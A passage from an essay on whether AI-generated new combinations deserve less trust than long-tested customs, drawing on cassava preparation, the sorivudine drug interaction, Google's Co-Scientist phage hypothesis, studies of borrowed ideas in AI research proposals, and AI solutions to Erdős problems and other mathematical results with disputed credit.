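Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "synthesis". Gottweis and colleagues want Co-Scientist to do more than "simply synthesizing existing information", by which they mean summarising it. Shalizi's "synthesis" is broad enough to include connecting sources in a way that none of them does. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect that large models may reveal "unprecedented connections" and patterns that no single person could see. If a model takes one fact from a paper on viruses and another from a paper on bacteria and proposes a third, both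 sides can agree on what happened while one calls it synthesis and the other discovery. A new proof doesn't settle this either, because it may consist entirely of familiar steps in a new order, and human mathematicians also use inherited methods.

Some of the disagreement is also about facts. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training text or entirely new. Open mathematical problems are new in this sense, so the 2026 proofs show that this tendency is not a strict limit. It may still hold on average, because a list of successes leaves out the failed attempts. It also seems more likely to hold for the cook, since a program can check each step of a formal proof but not a cassava recipe.

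The other factual question is how far AI systems are from finding things out for themselves. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do this, but held that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. They thought all existing systems were very far from the human ability to act on the world, revise their picture of it and set new goals. Co-Scientist has some of these abilities, since it proposes, criticises and revises hypotheses over many rounds, but people still choose its goals and carry out the experiments.

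### The case of the borrowed tails

Google's best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail through which it injects the DNA into a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect. A phage-inducible chromosomal island, or PICI, is a stretch of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that spreads by exploiting phages. PICIs matter to medicine because they can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance.

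José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had spent years studying capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs). They asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could have spread across bacterial species. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so widen their host range. The team had already reached the same conclusion by experiment but had not yet published it.

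They had, however, published much of what led up to it. In *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023) had shown that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only a tail from a phage. When the researchers disabled the phage's tail genes, the island stopped spreading. In particles from a strain whose phage could not make capsids, the only phage protein they found was the main component of the tail. They also found similar islands in very distantly related bacteria and suggested that the islands either could infect an exceptionally broad range of hosts or were very old and had diversified along with the bacteria. Elsewhere in the paper, they considered whether phages make more tails than they need.

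He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, later published the finding that Co-Scientist had matched. They had noticed a nearly identical island in seven species, which suggested that it was still moving between them. To see how, they used a strain of *Klebsiella* whose phage has short tails that the island can't use. When they activated the phage, the bacteria burst and released capsids that contained island DNA but had no tails. They mixed these capsids with loose tails from a phage that infects *E. coli*, and the island moved into *E. coli*. In another experiment, an island passed from *E. coli* to a species of *Enterobacter* and could return only after they added tails from an *E. coli* phage. They also identified the capsid proteins that determine which tails fit.

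The 2023 paper described islands that make their own capsids but need a tail, are widespread, and may have surplus tails available to them. The link between tails and hosts was general knowledge about phages. Co-Scientist's hypothesis contained the missing idea that the tails could come from the phages of other species. Gottweis and colleagues' short statement of the hypothesis does not mention capsids leaving the cell without a tail and acquiring one outside, the part that He and colleagues describe as a new biological entity.

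The inference was a real step, but a fairly short one for anyone who had the right papers and knew which question to ask. Penadés and his colleagues supplied the question, and they already knew that it had a good answer, which a researcher starting from scratch would not have known.

The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that Penadés was so shocked by the result that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He told the BBC that the system's four other hypotheses all made sense, and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, he was more measured, saying that the algorithm had looked at the available evidence and proposed the hypothesis that his team had reached through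 years of work. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, calling AI a "creative engine".

The BBC headline compares two different tasks. The scientists' years of work included the experiments that proved the idea, as the article acknowledges, while Co-Scientist only had to propose it. The article also wrongly says that the superbugs take the tails, when the islands do.

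The 2023 paper contained most of the ingredients of Co-Scientist's answer but stopped short of the answer itself. Critics made the opposite mistake when they said the answer was in the paper. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) repeats a headline from the blog Pivot to AI saying that the system had been "Fed the Team's Previous Paper with the Answer In It". The paper was open access and Co-Scientist can search the web, so it hardly matters whether the paper was supplied with the question.

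Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing whom Horizons interviewed, comes closest to a sensible verdict. She was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. She complained that Google's study was more of a showcase than a technical account, and that it used so much computing power that other scientists could not easily repeat it without Google's help.

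The winning hypothesis was therefore a new combination relative to the published literature, but it was not new to the person who asked for it or to the world, because Penadés's team had already confirmed it in the laboratory. Another suggestion was new even to the team, which had only begun to work on it when Penadés spoke to the BBC.

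## Whether an untested combination deserves less trust than a custom

The cook now has two ways to prepare bitter cassava, one that villagers have followed for generations and one that a language model has just put together. Most people would trust the older method more. Their reasoning, spelled out, goes something like this:

1. A practice that has survived has met its consequences. People followed it, and they tended to drop the versions that hurt them.
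2. Survival tracks benefit to people like the user.
3. The model's answer preserves the practice intact.
4. A new combination has met no consequences.
5. So, other things equal, the new combination deserves less trust.

Trust here means how likely the cook should think it, before trying a method, that the method does no harm.

Kramm, in *Four epistemic reasons to consult religious traditions*, examines a similar "test of time" argument. If a tradition has helped people solve problems in many different circumstances, it can probably still help, so it is worth consulting. This conclusion is more modest than step 5, since people can consult a tradition and then ignore it. Kramm separates the argument from a weaker one that relies on faithful transmission alone. The weaker one fails because people can accurately pass down a remedy that never worked. The case for custom therefore depends on the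 testing, which may provide strong evidence or almost none.

### What survival is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the cassava methods people think up are harmful, and that a harmful method has a 20% chance of surviving while a harmless one has an 80% chance. Harmless methods can disappear because they are tedious or the bread tastes bad. Out of 1,000 methods, 300 are harmful and 60 of those survive, while 560 of the 700 harmless ones survive. So 60 of the 620 survivors, or about 10%, are harmful, compared with 30% of untried methods from the same pool.

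In general, if *h* is the share of harmful methods at the start, and *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>G</sub> are the survival rates of harmful and harmless ones,

*P*(harmful | survived) = *h* · *s*<sub>H</sub> / (*h* · *s*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *h*) · *s*<sub>G</sub>)

This formula depends on the ratio of the two survival rates and does not include a method's age. If harmful methods survive at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.2, about 27% of the surviving methods are harmful, and a cook who trusts a method because of its long history is barely better off than one who picks an untried method.

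Now suppose somebody puts the new method through a laboratory test that catches 90% of harmful methods and passes 95% of harmless ones. The same formula gives about 4%.

| What the cook knows about the method | Harmful methods that get through | Harmless methods that get through | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried it | – | – | 30% |
| It survived a weak filter | 70% | 80% | 27% |
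| It survived a strong filter | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| It passed one good test | 10% | 95% | 4% |
| It survived a strong filter and passed the test | 2% | 76% | 1% |

The last row assumes that the filter and the test make their mistakes independently. If rounds of the weak filter were also independent of each other, a method would have to survive seventeen of them to match one good test. In practice they rarely are. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, for example, the granddaughter is no more likely to notice it than the grandmother was.

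The 30% for the untried method is the least certain number here, because it assumes that the model's suggestions are as risky as the ideas people have had for themselves. If the model has absorbed enough toxicology that only 5% of its suggestions are harmful, its untried method is less likely to be harmful than the custom that survived the strong filter. But the figure could also be higher than 30% when a cook asks for a quicker method, because the model may leave out steps that remove the cyanide. Finding the right figure requires testing many such suggestions.

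### Survival without a test

A practice can also last because people in power suppress criticism of it. Kramm's example is apartheid, whose defenders imprisoned Nelson Mandela for decades for criticising it. When critics go to prison, harmful and harmless practices survive at about the same rate, so survival is no evidence that a practice is harmless. Kramm also cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who found that many supposedly age-old traditions were fairly recent and served to promote national unity.

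Kramm's remedy is to check the history for silenced opponents and breaks in the tradition. This seems workable, and it suggests that the objection is stronger in politics than in cooking, because it is hard to force a whole region to cook badly, and people tend to report food that makes them sick.

Slow harm, like that from badly prepared cassava, is the more serious problem for food. Filtering can still work if families with the better method visibly do better and others copy all their practices, but the filter is weak, closer to 0.7 than to 0.2.

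### Who bears the cost

Food taboos in pregnancy show that a custom can last without benefiting the people who follow it. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites research from Fiji in which taboos cut women's risk of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30%. But it cites evidence from elsewhere that taboos on foods such as eggs, milk, fatty meat and fruit contribute to undernutrition in mothers and fetuses. *Exploring life cycle and health-related food taboos and their associated reasons*, a study of communities in Puntland, Somalia, reports that food taboos there fall mainly on women and children.

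If the people who enforce a custom are not the ones who go hungry, it may survive because it suits them. Suppose that the enforcers gain from customs that harm the followers, so that 90% of harmful customs survive but only 60% of harmless ones do. Then about 39% of the surviving customs are harmful, compared with 30% of untried ones, and a long history would be a reason for suspicion.

Outsiders can be too quick to see a custom this way. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a cross-cultural meta-analysis, suggests that many taboos among farming peoples are meant to prevent heavy babies and difficult deliveries. Several foraging peoples, including the !Kung and the Hadza, have no pregnancy taboos, which fits the idea that farming diets created the problem. This is a decent reply to anyone who considers only the loss of eggs from the diet. But a taboo meant to make birth easier could still leave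 the mother and child worse off overall.

So it also matters whether the person who suffers from a bad practice can change it. The Tukanoan woman who prepares the cassava decides how to cook it, but a pregnant woman who isn't allowed to choose her own food can't change a food rule that harms her. A model that passes on the rule as traditional wisdom gives her no way to see this difference.

### What the model leaves out

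A custom reaches the user through the model, and each retelling can lose something. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that hearsay weakens as evidence with every person who passes it on. Suppose a method has ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. All ten are then right about 82% of the time. If an altered method is as risky as an untried one, the custom's 10% chance of harm rises to about 13%. At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of harm rises to about 23%, and most of the benefit of the selection history is lost.

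A model can sometimes repair a custom too. If ten accounts each leave out a different step, anyone who reads only one learns a faulty method, but a model trained on all ten might recover every step. This works only when the accounts describe the same method, because otherwise the model combines steps into a method that nobody has followed.

This is the easiest weak point in the argument to fix, because the user can look up a description by someone who watched the method in use and compare the steps. For a new combination, the user will usually find descriptions of the separate parts at best.

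### Two identical recipes

A new combination has no selection history, but it may have good evidence behind it. If a program that picks steps and times at random happened to produce the same cassava recipe that a family has followed for ten generations, flour from both would contain the same amount of cyanide, because the amount depends on what the cook does to the roots.

A cook who has only the random card, and knows where it came from, should be wary, since most random recipes are bad. A cook who has only the family's card can be more relaxed. But once a cook compares the cards and sees that the recipes match, both deserve equal trust. History is evidence about a practice and doesn't change what the practice does, so the ten generations of meals that tested the family's recipe are equally good evidence about the random one.

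So other evidence can take history's place. If the cook has a reliable measurement of the cyanide in the flour, the family's record adds little about it, though the record may still add something about whatever the laboratory didn't measure.

If the family does things that the card leaves out, such as testing the roots by touch, then the two recipes are different practices, and the difference in trust comes from what the cooks do. The family may also value its recipe because it is theirs. Kramm counts this as a practical reason for keeping a tradition, separate from any reason to think that the tradition helps solve problems. It may well justify cooking the dish, but it is no reason to think that the recipe removes the cyanide.

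### Sound parts, unsound whole

A model's recipe may not deserve as much trust as its individual steps, even if people have used each of them for years. In 1993 the Japanese government approved sorivudine, a new antiviral drug for shingles. Within forty days, eighteen patients who took it had died, all of whom were also taking a cancer medicine that the body converts into fluorouracil. Among patients who took sorivudine alone or with other kinds of cancer drug, nobody died or showed symptoms of poisoning.

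Gut bacteria convert sorivudine into bromovinyluracil, which disables the liver enzyme that breaks down the cancer medicine fluorouracil. An ordinary dose of fluorouracil then builds up to a poisonous level. Neither sorivudine nor that dose of fluorouracil was deadly without the other.

The more parts a combination has, the more likely it is that some of them interact badly. If each pair independently has a 3% chance of interacting badly, a combination of five parts has ten pairs and about a 26% chance of at least one bad interaction. With ten parts there are 45 pairs, and the chance is about 75%. The steps of a tested custom have already been tried together, so their interactions have been tested too, at least for effects that people noticed. A good record for each part of a new combination rules out parts that are harmful by themselves, but it is weak evidence about the whole.

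### What can stand in for history

#### A mechanism that someone can check

The danger of sorivudine was predictable in 1986. Ben-Efraim, Shoval and de Clercq (1986), in *Enhancing effect of bromovinyldeoxyuridine on antitumour activity of 5-fluorouracil in mice*, describe earlier experiments in which BVU made fluorouracil more effective against leukaemia in mice, most likely by inhibiting its breakdown. They were interested in a stronger cancer treatment, but anyone who read this and knew that the body turns sorivudine into BVU could have predicted that an ordinary dose of fluorouracil might become an overdose for a patient taking sorivudine.

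A mechanism also covers cases that have not yet occurred. The deaths of 1993 are evidence about sorivudine and one family of medicines, but the mechanism applies to any drug that the body turns into BVU, including brivudine, a related antiviral. BfArM's *Direct Healthcare Professional Communication (DHPC) on brivudine*, a warning from the German drug regulator, tells doctors to wait at least four weeks after brivudine before starting fluorouracil or related drugs. The warning also covers the antifungal flucytosine.

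Language models explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a mechanism given in an answer should be trusted only as far as someone has checked it. The claim that extra drying lets the cyanide escape is useful if the cook can have the flour tested for cyanide. Even a correct mechanism explains only one effect of a combination and does not show what its other effects are.

#### An experiment

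After the deaths, researchers gave rats sorivudine together with tegafur, one of the medicines that the body turns into fluorouracil. Their fluorouracil levels rose sharply from the first day. Every rat died within ten days, with the same bloody diarrhoea and falling blood counts that doctors had reported in the patients.

Experiments can also catch slow harms that custom misses, as the cyanide measurements did for cassava flour. But they can miss harms they weren't designed to detect. Testing sorivudine by itself, however carefully, would have revealed almost nothing about this danger. The 90% detection rate in the table assumes that the test looks for the right harm.

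#### A computer-checked proof

In mathematics, a new combination can deserve full trust even though it has no selection history. A polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. On a cube, the shortest walk along the edges from one corner to another takes at most three steps. In the early days of linear programming (the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits), Hirsch asked whether the number of steps is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for the cube is six minus three. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that slightly exceeds this limit. That left mathematicians with a looser version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which the number of steps never grows faster than some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

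Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open group project in 2010 that tried and failed to prove or disprove the conjecture. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that it is false. Researchers had no settled opinion for the AI to restate. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way.

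Huiberts, who works on these problems, believed the result without looking at the proof because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In terms of the table, Lean lets through practically no false proofs, so it hardly matters how unreliable the author is. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists well over a hundred papers that one unreleased OpenAI model produced, and marks the families of results that have Lean versions. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the others "could have issues". Since the same model produced all the papers, the results with Lean versions deserve more trust because of the check.

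Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one people care about. Szeider (2026) did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* for another OpenAI result, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Szeider found that the Lean statement is a correct version of the result, with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

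If every step of a proof is valid, the whole proof is valid, so a program can check the steps one at a time. Drugs and recipes can't be checked this way. For example, two drugs that are harmless separately can be deadly together.

Advice based on a proven theorem can still be bad. Huiberts thinks the disproof has little practical relevance, even though the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is usually described as a walk along the edges of a polytope. According to an AI that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polytope in the proof has a number of dimensions that starts with a 1 followed by 10<sup>19</sup> zeros. Real software also uses tricks that the edge-walking description leaves out, such as slightly changing the numbers in the problem. A model would therefore be giving bad advice if it told a logistics company to drop its simplex software because of the theorem.

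### Stored-up and on-the-spot optimisation

Customs and new combinations can also be compared by when the work of finding a good answer took place. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, uses two terms from statistics for this. Direct, or on-the-spot, optimisation searches the options for a given problem *x* and picks the option *y* with the highest score *R*(*x*, *y*). Amortised, or stored-up, optimisation learns a rule *g* from earlier problems and their solutions, then answers *g*(*x*). A chess player who calculates ten moves ahead is using direct optimisation, while one who glances at the board and knows the right move is mostly using amortised optimisation.

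A custom preserves the results of past optimisation, and the person who follows it may have done none of that work. Among the Fuegians of South America, making an arrow takes fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials, and no single person invented the procedure. A language model's weights also store the results of past optimisation. When a model restates the four nights of soaking, it draws on what its weights retain from text about the villagers' accumulated experience.

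When the cook asks for something quicker, the model may blend methods it has learned without comparing them. Or it may write out twenty candidates, score them and return the best. The second approach can give the reader a record of the options and their scores to inspect. Often the only explanation for a custom is that people have always done it that way.

On-the-spot search is only as reliable as the score it uses to choose among candidates. In mathematics, the score can come from Lean. For cassava, unless someone tests the flour, the score is the model's own guess about which recipe is safest, and a longer search can then make the chosen recipe look safer than it is. Suppose ten recipes are equally safe and the model's guesses about them have random, normally distributed errors. The recipe with the highest score wins only because its error is the most favorable, and on average it will look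 about 1.5 standard deviations safer than it is. With a hundred recipes, the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations.

Stored answers have the advantage on recurring problems where nobody has a good way to score a new idea, while on-the-spot search has it on new problems where the score is reliable. Preparing cassava without a laboratory is clearly in the first group, but a cheap and accurate cyanide test in the kitchen would start to move it into the second.

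### Where custom loses

Inherited knowledge goes out of date when conditions change, as Swedish driving handbooks did when the country switched to driving on the right in 1967. Suppose a farming village forbids pregnant women certain foods to keep babies small, and this once prevented deaths in childbirth. If a hospital that can perform caesareans opens nearby, most of the benefit disappears but the undernutrition remains. However old the taboo is, what matters is how long the hospital has been open compared with how long people need to notice that the rule no longer helps.

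Experience cannot correct some false beliefs, however long people rely on them. Computer scientists have derived many lower bounds from the exponential time hypothesis, and Szeider points out that all of them now depend on a false assumption. He calculated that one version of the new algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold. In everyday use, the false hypothesis and the true one predict the same thing, so programmers would not have noticed the mistake, and it took a new proof with no track record to reveal it.

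Trusting custom too readily also has a drawback, since every custom was once untried. If everybody does the same thing, the filter has no alternatives to select from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn a skill by imitating the most skilled person they can find. Using AI made their copying more accurate but their results more alike. In one population, people let AI do most of the work, which halved both the typical copying error and the spread of results. In another, they used it for suggestions, which cut the error by 20% and the spread by only 5%. The heavy users were ahead at first, but after eighteen generations the others overtook them, because a wider spread produces more outstanding individuals to copy. In a mixed population, heavy use still took over, since each person gained by switching to it.

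The researchers assumed the loss of variety in that simulation, based on earlier studies of AI-assisted writing. A model that offers cooks untried combinations could just as well add variety. The cook can try such a combination without trusting it yet, by preparing a small batch and having the flour measured before anyone eats it.

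## Answers that are easily put in the wrong class

A cook who mistakes an untried cassava method for a village custom will probably serve the dish without a test batch. People also make the opposite mistake and treat something others worked out long ago as a discovery.

| Mistake | Example | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking old content for new | A team announces an AI proof of something that a 1981 paper already settled | The earlier authors lose credit, and readers miss any corrections that followed |
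| Taking new content for established | A programmer installs a software package whose name a model invented | Nobody tests the content, because everyone assumes that others have |

Old answers include more than inherited consensus. A result in one forgotten paper may have no users, but it is still wrong to call it new. When a model produces such a result without citing the paper, the answer is a rediscovery, whether or not the model learned it from the original paper in training.

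The harm from misclassifying an answer depends on the subject. Mistaking an old proof for a new one wastes effort and denies its author credit, but the theorem is true either way. In medicine or cooking, someone who mistakes a new mixture for an established one consumes it in the false belief that it has been tested.

### Research proposals with hidden sources

Si and colleagues (2024) reported that experts rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than human ones. The experts scored each proposal for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, but were not told to look for copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 researchers who study language technology to assume that each document had borrowed its ideas and to look for the source.

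Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals on the experts' self-declared specialities, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, using Si and colleagues' code. The other 14 were showcase examples: four proposals published by Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two existing papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method was a mix of two or three papers. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

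The source authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. In another six, the experts had given a score of 4 or 5 but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors. Including those cases raises the total to 36%. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone means the true rate behind the 24% could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposes measuring how certain a model is of its answers by building a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues had already described the same object as a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the other parts of the proposal also have counterparts in that paper. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. Si and colleagues' expert reviewers had not noticed it, probably because they were judging how novel the idea seemed rather than where it came from.

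People who presume copying may find it too easily, as Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge. In four cases the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, and the published figures include those corrections. But the experts had limited time and could easily have missed sources, so Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher than they report.

A score of 4 is harder to interpret than a 5. It means that a proposal borrowed without credit, but the proposal may still be new. If it combines methods from three papers for the first time, it is a new combination with missing citations. Similarly, Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails drew on a 2023 paper that came close to the hypothesis but did not propose it. Only the seven documents with a confirmed 5, or 14%, are clearly old content in new words.

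The examples picked for display did no better than the new proposals. Five of the 14 had a confirmed 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals. The numbers are small, but the people who picked the examples had evidently not excluded the borrowed ones.

Claude's proposals had also been through an automatic originality check. The software searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, for up to 100 related papers, narrowed them to the ten most similar and had Claude compare the proposal with each. It discarded about 1% of proposals. If about 19% of the rest were borrowed, as the 36 fresh ones suggest, the check caught roughly one borrowed proposal in twenty, even if every proposal it discarded was borrowed.

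In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi found that models recognised copying less often when they had to find the source themselves. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 480 existing papers as disguised proposals. A model given both the original and the disguised version recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the original through Semantic Scholar, the rate fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. They also tried 36 of the disguised proposals on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and on OpenScholar, an academic search system, and neither detected any.

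Search has improved since then. At PAN 2026, a competition in text analysis, the organisers had language models merge two to four genuine papers into one fake paper, and the entrants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system placed 85% of the sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first hundred. The system did best when it searched with one sentence at a time instead of longer passages. The task was easier than a real search, because the collection contained the sources of every fake paper and the organisers had favoured fakes that still carried recoverable traces of their sources.

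Better search would make passing a check much stronger evidence that a proposal isn't borrowed. Suppose one proposal in five is borrowed. If a check catches 5% of the borrowed proposals, about 19% of the proposals that pass are still borrowed, so passing is almost no evidence. If it catches 85%, fewer than 4% of the proposals that pass are borrowed.

It is still unclear whether newer models borrow less than the 2024 systems behind the 24% figure. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) asked six experts to rate research plans from five set-ups, most of them modelled on newer systems. The set-ups based on Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. Each average comes from only six ratings, and some scores differ between the paper's abstract and its results table. The bigger problem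 is that these experts, like Si and colleagues' reviewers, rated how novel the plans seemed to them. Saraogi and colleagues say they did not repeat the search for sources, so their ratings neither confirm nor overturn the 24% for newer systems.

### The Erdős problems

Experts can argue about whether two methods are the same. Solved mathematical problems leave less to argue about, but somebody still has to find the earlier solution.

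The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. The site's label "open" means roughly that at least one professional has looked online for a solution and found none. In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the complete count, including failures.

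| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Of those 13, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of those 13, apparently new | 4 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers solved the wrong question, often a trivial one, because the problem contained a misprint or an ambiguous term. For five of the nine old solutions, Aletheia pointed to the published answer, so the website had wrongly listed those problems as unsolved. For the other four, Aletheia produced its own solution and people later found the earlier one.

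Problem 397 is one of those four, and its solution is simple enough to check by hand. A central binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose *m* things out of 2*m*. For *m* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 it is 2, 6, 20 and 70. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of some of these numbers equal a product of others. Aletheia answered that there are infinitely many, and gave one for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards. The left side uses *m* = *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2, and the right side uses *m* = *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1. With *k* = 3 this gives

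20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49).

C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 both come to 5,544.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same example together. The problem then turned out to be essentially a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter on a forum page about the test had called the question "too easy".

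Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces material from its training without acknowledging the source. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken its four solutions from the published ones, but the logs do not record what the model's weights had retained.

Two of the four cases probably differ in this respect. Problem 1089 concerns how many points guarantee a given number of different distances between them. A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai answers it, though they seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's reasoning never mentions that paper but mentions its 1983 sequel many times, and Feng and colleagues think subconscious plagiarism very likely. In its solution to part of problem 935, Aletheia used the same construction that Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's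 site, had posted there in November 2025 under a nearly identical problem. The post was too recent to be in the model's training text, and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page, so it must have reached the construction without van Doorn's help, although the ingredients are well known to specialists. A reader could not tell from the two solutions alone that the first was probably absorbed and the second was not.

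The team at one point counted nine new solutions. Further searching and advice from outside experts had reduced the count to five by the time the paper first appeared, and van Doorn's observation about problem 935 reduced it to four. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed too minor. The solution to problem 652, one of the four, follows immediately from results already in the literature.

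That also helps explain why AI solutions to these problems so often turn out to be old. A mathematician who answers a famous question usually knows it and says so, but an easy answer to an obscure question can sit in a remark or a blog post for decades. Erdős himself overlooked an answer to problem 333, which follows at once from a theorem that he and Donald Newman published in 1977, before he posed the question. People on social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving this problem.

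The team spent longer searching for earlier solutions and working out whether each answer addressed the intended question than checking the mathematics. Judging the system only by its successes would leave out that work and the hours spent on the 137 answers that were simply wrong.

### Who gets credit for harder problems

The team's experts judged that none of the apparently new Erdős solutions would make a research paper by itself. AI has since solved far harder problems, including the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and these have also led to arguments about credit. The proof checker Lean cannot settle these arguments, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not who found it first. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, puts OpenAI's October release at 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers, none with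 Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Whether or not a paper has been checked in Lean, someone still has to search the literature, which Feng's team found slow even for a handful of results.

The most prominent example is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) set out the committee's position on 25 November 2026 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. But Douglas and colleagues also say that the earlier work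 on which the construction rests is "not properly credited". They plan to judge the fairness of attribution, as well as correctness, in the other proofs they review.

The complaint about credit doesn't undermine the theorem, but it affects what people can conclude about the AI. A reader who attributes the whole construction to OpenAI will overestimate how much of it was new.

In another dispute, the two sides disagree about whether there was any influence at all. A famous problem in mathematics is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on it, with help from language models, when OpenAI produced an AI solution. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician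 at OpenAI, denied this. He said the company's model had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, by totally different means. The solution to the full problem did follow a method similar to the pair's. The model developed it over a weekend, and Buckmaster says the news had already reached OpenAI by then.

Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts to Codex, its programming assistant, could not have influenced the system. Buckmaster attributes much of the pair's success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If OpenAI's model had learned from the same work, both groups could have arrived at similar methods without either copying the other. The similarity of the two proofs is consistent with both this explanation and Buckmaster's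 allegation.

Sometimes even specialists can't say whether a method is old. Henry Yuen wrote *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* after an AI proof extended one of his papers on quantum information. He thought researchers in another field probably knew the techniques already, but spending about an hour questioning ChatGPT about the wider context left him frustrated. He ended up asking for experts who found the calculations familiar.

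### Provenance and priority

The provenance of a piece of content is where it came from and through whom it passed. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which scholars use ChatGPT to draft a paragraph that closely follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith. The scholars have never heard of Smith, and the model does not mention her. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but Smith gets no credit for her idea.

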